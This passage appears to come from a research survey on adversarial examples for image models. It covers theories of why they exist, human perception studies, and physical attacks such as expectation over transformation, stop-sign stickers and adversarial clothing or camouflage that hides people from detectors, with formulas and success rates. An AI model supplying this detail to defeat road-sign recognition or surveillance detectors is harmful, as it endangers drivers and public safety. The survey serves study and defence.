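A third explanation is based on the number of dimensions in the data. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a link between a classifier's error rate and the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. The link holds for any classifier, but the proof assumes the data are spread evenly over a sphere.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1. The errors are as far as possible from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches only about 11 degrees from the pole, so most of the globe is far from it. On a sphere with 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies very close to the equator, so a cap must reach almost to the equator to contain 1% of it. The average point is then only about 0.006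 from the nearest error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Gilmer and colleagues trained three networks on data of this kind and found that the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to pictures with random noise. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, at least half of the copies are within 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from an error, in L2 distance. The noise typically moves a picture of 150,528 values by 388 standard deviations. This argument assumes nothing about what real photographs look like, but strictly speaking it limits the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the original picture.

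Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did not assume that the data are spread evenly. Their simplest theorem places several classes on a sphere. The more densely a class is packed at its densest point, the less the theorem guarantees.

The main weakness of the geometric explanation is that photographs of dogs probably fill a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) found by calculation that a classifier on a 100-dimensional sphere can be quite resistant when both classes occupy small regions. Attacks are avoidable even for the data that Gilmer and colleagues used. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes these data as two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1.0 and 1.3. A rule that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the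 centre makes no mistakes, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect resistant classifier from a modest number of examples, although this is very difficult for standard networks.

The proofs show how a few errors can endanger almost every input, but not why a network makes those errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. High dimensions still seem to matter, since *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that the number of input dimensions affects both untargeted and targeted attacks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*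 (2025) proves that even networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything from data, have adversarial examples. Predictive patterns therefore can't be the only cause.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, changed it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the set of "cat" pictures extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to one that the network would confidently call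 a cat.

Across 18 networks, those more resistant to attack had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most resistant had about 250 dimensions. The method may produce part of this correlation. Every sample begins as noise, and a fragile network becomes confident after only a small change, so its samples keep most of the noise's variety. The high number of dimensions could therefore be a result of the fragility as much as a cause of it.

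### Too little data, or a cost in accuracy

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues argued that a classifier needs more training data to resist attacks than to be accurate on ordinary pictures. An invented example shows how this can happen. Each picture has 10,000 values, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5 on every value. A classifier can use a single training picture as its list of weights. It multiplies each value of a new picture by the matching weight and adds up the results, and a positive sum means it puts the new picture in the same class as the training picture. This gets about 99.99% of new pictures right, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels out.

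But an attacker can exploit that noise, because large random weights give some values far too much influence. If the attacker can change each value by 0.5, accuracy falls to almost zero. Averaging four training pictures reduces the noise in the weights and raises accuracy under attack to about 30%, and averaging sixteen raises it above 99.9%. Ordinary accuracy was nearly perfect from the start, so a normal test would not have shown that the classifier needed more data.

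Tsipras and colleagues argued that resistance to attack can conflict with accuracy, however much data is available. Suppose an attacker can't alter one strong clue, which gives the right label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak clues, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak clues gives the right label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on them. An attacker who can shift each weak clue by 0.06 reverses that average and makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue stays at 95% with or without an attack. Ilyas and colleagues, whose theoretical model builds on that of Tsipras and colleagues, call clues like the weak ones non-robust features.

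Whether accuracy conflicts with resistance to adversarial changes depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case, very similar to their own model, in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant, but only adversarial training produces such a classifier. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. People recognize objects accurately and aren't fooled by these perturbations in normal viewing. This suggests that photographs contain enough robust information for accurate recognition, although people learn from far more than labelled photographs.

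### Features that share space

The most recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, and a network seems to represent a feature, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 512 numbers can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. This overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

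Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, so the features interfere little with each other. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, "cat" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although the attacker didn't change that feature directly.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the models packed in more of them and, with one exception, became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they looked for indirect signs of it. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the features in a layer's output, worked better on the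 more resistant versions of the network, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last of the network's four stages, ordinary pictures activated 126 features on average and pictures altered by the PGD attack activated 351, but pictures altered by the FGSM attack activated only 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used small models where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features alone. The perturbations found by PGD, a standard attack algorithm, pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated attack, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score 0. When they gave a model enough dimensions to keep its classes at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

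The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of image classifiers and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes' scores. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to fit ten classes into two numbers, but only 0.16 when it had ten numbers. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have far more than ten, and attackers still fool them easily. If superposition is a main cause there, the interference must be mostly among features in earlier layers, and those features are much harder to identify. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that every adversarial example depends on it.

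### What explains transfer?

The explanation that transfer depends on non-robust features has the most direct evidence. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by other adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. We would expect this if transfer depends on networks learning the same fragile patterns. Nakkiran's examples, which contain no predictive patterns, don't transfer. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks computed on an ordinary network barely affected an adversarially trained one, which also fits the explanation, since adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns.

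Superposition is another possible mechanism. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of small models from different random starting points. When the features in the training data occurred independently, each model arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data strongly determined which features occurred together, both models arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% transferred.

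Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer, but linearity alone doesn't give two models similar weights. The similarity has to come from what the models learned. High-dimensional geometry can put errors close to every picture, but it doesn't explain why two networks would make the same errors.

These explanations are largely compatible. A network may learn a fragile pattern because it predicts the label, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, and respond almost linearly when an attacker changes it. The main disagreement is about what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. The experiment with mislabelled pictures doesn't settle this, because Gorton and Lewis can also explain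 its result. In their account, the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features.

### Do the changes affect people?

If perturbations contain real information about another class, people might respond to it slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns to stop them from processing the picture further. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat or dog. The researchers had computed the perturbations on ten networks, with a budget of 32/255, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the blur at the edges of human vision. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down, which kept the amount of distortion the same but almost eliminated the effect on other networks.

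People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the control pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and estimates the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, Elsayed and colleagues made people choose between cat and dog when the picture showed neither, but something else such as an aeroplane. People chose the attack's target class more often than chance would predict.

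These perturbations were large and may have caused some of the extra mistakes by hiding important details. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to look at similar pictures of cats and dogs, the error rate was still 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control pictures.

Their main experiments therefore used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most careful version, one copy of an omelette photograph, for example, was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the copy more like a cat in some questions and the copy more like a truck in others. Their answers changed with the question, so a preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could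 not explain the results.

Averaged over all budgets, people agreed with the networks about 53% to 57% of the time, slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. At a budget of 2/255, people made the choice that the attack predicted 52% of the time in the version with two questions, while a network that wasn't used to compute the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time.

Earlier studies, which used images with much more obvious changes, disagreed about how far people share the machines' errors. Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often predict which label a machine would give. Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to be making educated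 guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way because the two copies of each image were nearly identical.

Participants made few errors when they simply had to classify single pictures, even at 16/255, so the experiments don't show that people looking at an altered photograph in the normal way mistake it for something else. They don't show that human vision is immune to adversarial examples either. Nobody can compute a gradient for a brain, so researchers have tested people only with perturbations made for artificial networks. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people with unlimited time may be more resistant, or may have different weaknesses that attacks made on such networks don't reveal.

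## How does a perturbation survive printing and the camera?

A perturbation can lose much of its effect when it is printed, lit and photographed before reaching the model. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) computed patches for five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, to fool two object detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 with the patch added digitally to the image. When the patches were printed on a $35,000 printer and stuck to the objects, average confidence was 0.90.

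### What the printer and camera destroy

Printers can't reproduce every colour a file can hold, and colours can vary from one print to the next. Camera sensors add random noise. In Biton and colleagues' laboratory, 78% of pixels changed between photographs of the same still scene taken 30 seconds apart. The camera's software then typically smooths noise, sharpens edges and compresses the picture, mainly by discarding fine detail.

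Distance can similarly erase a perturbation. Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8. From twice as far away, the camera records roughly one pixel where there were four, so the changes average to zero. A change of +8 to all four would survive. A slanting view also squeezes the pattern in one direction, and shadows or glare alter its colours unevenly.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested some of these effects separately by editing adversarial examples made from 1,000 pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of attacks made with FGSM, the one-step method, or with repeated small steps. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, including up to 80–90% of the attacks made with repeated steps.

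They also ran the first experiment with photographed prints. They printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light, and cropped each picture automatically using markers on the page. They had full access to the model, Inception v3, and used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack. The table gives the results for a budget of 16/255. The last column shows the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

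| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographed prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The model classified 71–80% of the unaltered prints correctly, so all three attacks had some effect on paper. But the attack that worked best on digital files worked worst in print, probably because repeated steps produce finer patterns. High confidence didn't help the attacks survive. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only pictures that the model got wrong with at least 80% confidence before printing, the share of attacks undone by printing and photographing rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the method that used repeated small steps.

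### The objection from distance and angle

Kurakin and colleagues held the phone roughly straight above the page, whereas a car's camera sees a road sign from a changing position. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this movement would defeat the attack. They printed 100 photographs of stop signs and altered versions of them, then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the object detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered in repeated small steps. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

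The researchers then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but recognized it in the rest. A car that took a majority vote over many frames would therefore still stop.

The test at 1.5 metres is weaker than it looks, because the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues also found an exception in FGSM pictures computed against a separate sign classifier. These pictures worked better from further away, where YOLO found 7% of them, compared with 30% of the unaltered signs. The pictures had coarser patterns, and Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at some particular distance. None of their attacks had taken distance into account, and they left open whether anyone could compute a perturbation that works from most viewpoints.

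OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) replied within about a week. It conceded that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, since an altered cat picture stopped working when enlarged by just 0.2%. Computing the perturbation over many randomly resized copies of the picture at once made it survive resizing. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the calculation made it survive those as well.

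### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method *expectation over transformation* (EOT) and extended it to solid objects. A transformation t is anything that happens to the picture between the attacker's file and the model, such as a rotation or a change of light. The attacker chooses a range of transformations and looks for the change δ that maximizes

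E[log P(y | t(x + δ)) − λ·d(t(x + δ), t(x))]

Here E is the average over transformations drawn at random from the range, and P is the model's confidence in y, the wrong label the attacker wants. The function d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Carlini and Wagner's attack similarly balances misclassification against the size of the change, but for a single view.

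For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface. One step of the calculation works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random views, each with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. Athalye and colleagues used 40 at a time.
2. Render the object in each view and compute how the expression in brackets would change with each surface colour.
3. Average these gradients over all the views, and adjust the surface colours slightly in the direction that raises the average.

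Suppose the gradients for one spot on the surface are +3, +2 and −1 in three views, and 0 in a fourth, where the spot is hidden. The average is +1, so the attacker raises the spot's colour value, although this slightly weakens the attack in the third view. The gradients are easy to compute because, for a fixed view, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant.

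Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball. They picked the target labels at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, and took 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints. Inception v3 classified them as follows:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
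| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The wrong labels were often related to the target label, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

These results answer Lu and colleagues' question for classifiers, at least when the attacker has the model's parameters. A perturbation must be larger to survive rotation, shifting and resizing than to survive rotation alone, and solid objects generally need larger changes than flat pictures. The averaging method doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work for views outside the chosen range, and if the range is too wide, no perturbation will work.

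### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Attackers often add two penalties to the calculation. Both come from the 2016 paper *Accessorize to a Crime*, in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames.

The first penalty is the *non-printability score*. For each colour p in the pattern, the attacker multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours q, and then adds up the products:

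NPS = Σₚ Πq |p − q|

If p is printable, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. For a printer that can produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white scores 0. The penalty pushes each colour towards one that the printer can produce, even if another colour would have fooled the model more effectively. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied between 3D prints, so a fixed list of printable colours would not have been reliable. They included random colour errors among the transformations instead.

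The second penalty, *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σ √[(p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²]

where p(i,j) is the value in row i and column j. In a single row, the values 0, 1, 0, 1 score 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 scores only 1. A low score means broad areas of similar colour, which survive distance, blur and compression better than fine grain. The attacker gives up the fine detail that makes digital attacks so effective at small budgets.

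### From faint noise to patches and stickers

All these measures make the necessary change larger. The camera must also be able to register the change, and someone who alters a real object can't alter the background. Much of the work on physical attacks therefore moved from invisible changes to visible patches.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, argued that attackers may not need invisibility, because many systems run without anyone checking each picture, and a person who notices a patch may take it for art. They used EOT to compute a round sticker, averaging over many photographs and over the sticker's position, size and rotation so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the label changed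 to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. Brown and colleagues suggest that because a classifier has to give the whole picture one label, it learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object. They expected an object detector to report a toaster and still find everything else. Hiding a person from a detector therefore needs a pattern computed for that purpose. The patch transferred only partly to another company's phone app, where it had to fill a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues thought this result might have been weaker because they had not used a printability penalty.

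Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They confined the perturbation to areas shaped like graffiti or abstract art, because people are used to seeing vandalized signs. To calculate the perturbation, they used the non-printability score and averaged over many views. These included real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, since simulated transformations can miss physical effects.

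They tested the stickers from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The abstract stickers produced the speed-limit label in all 15, and the graffiti version in 10. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers worked in 84.8% of the frames. Similar stickers succeeded against a second classifier in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the car. A majority vote over the frames, the safeguard that Lu and colleagues had proposed, would have given the wrong answer for both classifiers.

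The attack was easier than one on a real car would be, because Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers, had full access to them, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the stickers produced the attackers' chosen label only 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although at least 90% of the answers were still wrong.

The hand cropping matters because a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues tested the stickers on standard detectors and found that they didn't fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), which claims to present the first examples that do, and Eykholt and colleagues extended their own method to the YOLO detector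 the same month. Lu and colleagues had been right that ordinary perturbations fail when the camera moves and that fooling a classifier doesn't mean fooling a detector, but both problems could be overcome.

### Putting the real printer and camera into the calculation

EOT covers only the effects that the attacker thinks to simulate. In another approach, Jan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the combined distortions of the printer and camera, which lets the attacker compute gradients through the network.

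In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), Xu, Szyller and colleagues used a real printer and phone camera instead. At each step of PGD, they printed the current pictures, photographed the page and gave the photograph to the model. This shows how well the attack works when printed, but nobody can compute a gradient through a real printer. They therefore calculated the gradient for the photograph and applied it directly to the file, as if printing and photographing had only added a fixed amount to each colour value. This works because brightening a pixel in the file normally brightens the same spot in the photograph. The direction of the change is then right even if its size is wrong, and PGD uses only the direction.

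Xu and colleagues tried this on six photographs. The classifier, ResNet-50, got five right when they were printed unaltered. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it got three of the six prints right after ordinary PGD, but none after the version that accounts for the printer and camera. It got three right when given that second set as image files instead of prints, so the perturbations had become specialized for print.

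This suggests that faint perturbations can work on paper after all, though six pictures are a very small sample. The attacker also had the model's parameters and could practice with the same printer and phone used in the test, and markers on the page kept the pictures aligned. Xu and colleagues tested faint patches against an object detector only in a driving simulator, where patches with a budget of 8/255 reduced AP from 43.3% to 4.2%.

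Biton and colleagues used a projector instead of a printer. The attacker projects a pattern onto the object, photographs it, adjusts the pattern and repeats, which is much faster than printing each version. In one example, the detector still identified a cup with a confidence of 1.0 despite a printed patch, while a projected pattern hid the cup completely. They also tried the method outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. The method needs a stationary object with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight, and works better with a powerful projector and a light-coloured surface. The projected patterns altered the picture more than the printed patches did.

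## How can clothing or paint hide a person or vehicle from a detector?

Hiding a person from an object detector is harder than making a classifier mislabel a picture, because the detector produces many overlapping predictions for the same person, and the attack must defeat all of them. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, which divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. A 416 × 416 pixel picture has 13 × 13 cells, which gives 845 candidate boxes. Each box has an *objectness* score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object, and a score for each class.

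When several boxes cover the same object, detectors normally use a step called *non-maximum suppression* to keep the box with the highest confidence and discard the others that overlap it. Suppose three boxes cover a man, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. If a pattern on his shirt lowers only the first score, to 0.1, the detector reports the second box instead. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes usually overlap with one object. It also notes that a pattern can cover a whole stop sign, but the paper's patterns for people leave the face, hands and legs visible.

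### A patch on cardboard

Thys and colleagues computed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. They minimized

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

The first term penalises unprintable colours, the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and α and β set their weights. L_obj is the highest objectness score of any box in the picture. Once that box's score falls below another's, the next step lowers the other box's score instead.

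They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the current patch onto the centre of each person it found. They then adjusted the patch using expectation over transformation, adding random noise and randomly changing its rotation, size, brightness and contrast. They also tried lowering the score for the class "person", or the product of that score and objectness. The last column of the table gives the share of people that YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4.

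| What the patch lowers | AP | People still detected |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| "Person" score | 82.1% | 77.6% |
| Objectness × "person" score | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Objectness | 25.5% | 26.5% |

The detector scores 100% without a patch only because Thys and colleagues took its own boxes on the unaltered pictures as the correct answers.

Lowering the class score tended to change the label instead of removing the box. One patch that lowered the product of the two scores ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch works less well on other models that have no teddy bear class.

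Even the best patch left about a quarter of the people detected. When it failed, it was usually off-centre on the person, whereas the calculation used to design it had always placed it in the middle. Thys and colleagues also filmed a person holding a printed copy, which they thought worked quite well in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first picks out regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one.

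### Moving cloth

A shirt wrinkles and stretches as the wearer moves, while cardboard stays flat. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed a T-shirt with a patch made using Thys and colleagues' method. The patch hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames.

To find out how cloth deforms, they filmed people walking in a checkerboard shirt and followed the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then fitted a *thin plate spline*, a smooth warp that moves each tracked corner to its new position. A pixel at position (φ, ψ) moves in each direction by

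Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ·U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the pixel's distance from the i-th corner. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum bends it locally. When Xu and colleagues included these warps in the calculation, success against YOLOv2 rose from 48% to 74% in digital tests and from 37% to 57% on film. Against Faster R-CNN, the finished shirt succeeded in 61% of digital frames and 47% of filmed ones.

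The shirt worked best within 4 metres of the camera and within 20 degrees of facing it. At 30 degrees part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not record it clearly. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 63% of frames when he ran on the spot, 53% when he crouched and 32% when he sat, because sitting hid more of the pattern. Busy surroundings made less difference than posture, with success rates of 73% in an office and 54% at a crossroads.

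Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, but the patches worked less well with them, both in digital tests and on real shirts. They thought the warps made the calculation too difficult. The two results may differ because Xu and colleagues used warps measured on a moving person, while Wu's team simulated random crumpling.

### More than one detector

In digital tests, a T-shirt pattern computed to fool one of the two detectors, YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, fooled the other in only 10–13% of frames. Xu and colleagues therefore computed a pattern against both at once, at each step giving more weight to the detector it was fooling less. Compared with equal weights, this raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN from 32% to 47% but lowered it against YOLOv2 from 60% to 53%.

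Wu and colleagues studied transfer between detectors more systematically. For each detector, they minimized a penalty added up over all candidate boxes:

Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Here Sᵢ is the raw score of box i, and a score above zero means the detector reports an object there. Boxes with scores of 2, 0 and −3 add 9, 1 and 0 to the penalty. The calculation therefore focuses on the boxes most likely to reveal the person and leaves out those whose scores are already well below zero. The researchers computed the patches from 10,000 photographs and pasted them onto people in other photographs. The table gives the AP of three detectors.

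| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey | 48.0% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6% | 40.2% | 23.5% |
| Computed on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN | 17.5% | 39.0% | 23.2% |

A plain grey rectangle caused more than half of the drop on Faster R-CNN by covering part of the body. A test without such a control therefore overstates the computed pattern's effect. The patch computed on YOLOv2 alone beat the combined one on all three detectors, so adding a second surrogate doesn't always improve transfer.

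The patterns worked less well on clothes. Wu and colleagues photographed a person in eight shirts at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, but did not work well against other detectors. Printed posters had easily fooled one of these detectors, FCOS, but the shirts did not. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training pictures than a poster does.

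### Seeing the wearer from the side

A camera to one side of the wearer sees only the edge of a patch on the chest. Covering the garment with copies of the patch doesn't fully solve the problem, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a patch by Thys and colleagues on the YOLOv2 detector. The whole patch reduced the detector's average precision to 35.2%, but random pieces of a tiled version reduced it only to 82.7%.

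Hu and colleagues designed their own adversarial texture, AdvTexture, so that any piece of it should fool the detector. They first trained a network to generate a texture of any size, using the same calculation at every position so that no area would be weaker than another. Then they searched for the best small block to repeat across the cloth. They treated the block's opposite edges as joined, so that the search also covered pieces spanning neighboring copies of the block. Random pieces of the finished texture reduced AP to 36.2%.

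To test AdvTexture on clothes, Hu and colleagues filmed three people turning slowly in a full circle 2 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors. The AdvTexture clothes reduced YOLOv2's AP to 35.9%. With the older patches, whether single or tiled, it stayed above 95%. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the attack's success rate was 74.3% on YOLOv2, 93.0% on Faster R-CNN and 85.5% on Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector. On YOLOv3 it was 70.1%, but only after they halved the size of the pictures before giving them to the detector, which a wearer can't do with someone else's camera.

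The amount of visible cloth made a large difference. A dress succeeded 89.3% of the time, a T-shirt 77.1% and a skirt 28.7%. All the clothes worked less well from the side, where less of the cloth is visible. The camera was 1.38 metres above the ground, roughly chest height, so the test doesn't show how well the clothes work against a camera mounted high on a wall.

Larger patterns are also harder for detectors with added defences to handle. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found that patch size affects how well such defences work.

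### Looking ordinary

A dress covered in AdvTexture may escape the software but attract the attention of people nearby. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), Hu, Chu and colleagues therefore designed a pattern, AdvCaT, to resemble ordinary camouflage. They asked 93 people to rate pictures of T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). AdvCaT scored 4.89, significantly higher than five other adversarial patterns, while two ordinary fabrics scored 6.08 and 5.05.

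A camouflage pattern is hard to compute with gradients because its patches come in a few fixed colours, and a pixel can't be halfway between green and brown. Hu and colleagues scattered coloured control points over the cloth, each making nearby pixels more likely to take its colour. A point's influence at distance d is e^(−d/α), where α sets how sharply it fades. If α is 1 and a pixel is 1 unit from a green point and 3 units from a brown one, the influences are 0.37 and 0.05, so the pixel has an 88% chance of being green. Moving a point changes these chances smoothly, so gradients can be used to find better positions for the points.

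They computed the pattern on a 3D model of a clothed person. Warping a T-shirt's flat pieces of fabric directly would put colours in the wrong places, because parts that meet at a seam on the finished shirt may be far apart on the flat pieces. They therefore warped the pattern on a second map, which keeps neighbouring parts together, and converted the result back to the flat pieces.

When three actors wore the real clothes in front of Faster R-CNN, the success rate was 85.9% for designs made with simulated warping and 19.3% for those made without it. Random camouflage never worked. The result supports Xu and colleagues' view that modelling the movement of cloth helps, provided that the model is realistic.

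In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built camouflage from small square tiles instead. The calculation adjusts the pattern on each tile and chooses a tile for every position in a grid, penalizing edges that don't match. This gives finer control over small areas than moving a limited set of points. In simulated scenes, AdvTiles hid people from YOLOv5 in 97.5% of pictures, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. Tiled versions of two older, more conspicuous patterns did almost as well, at 96.9% and 97.2%, so the main advance is being this effective while looking like camouflage. The main results don't include people's ratings of how natural the camouflage looks.

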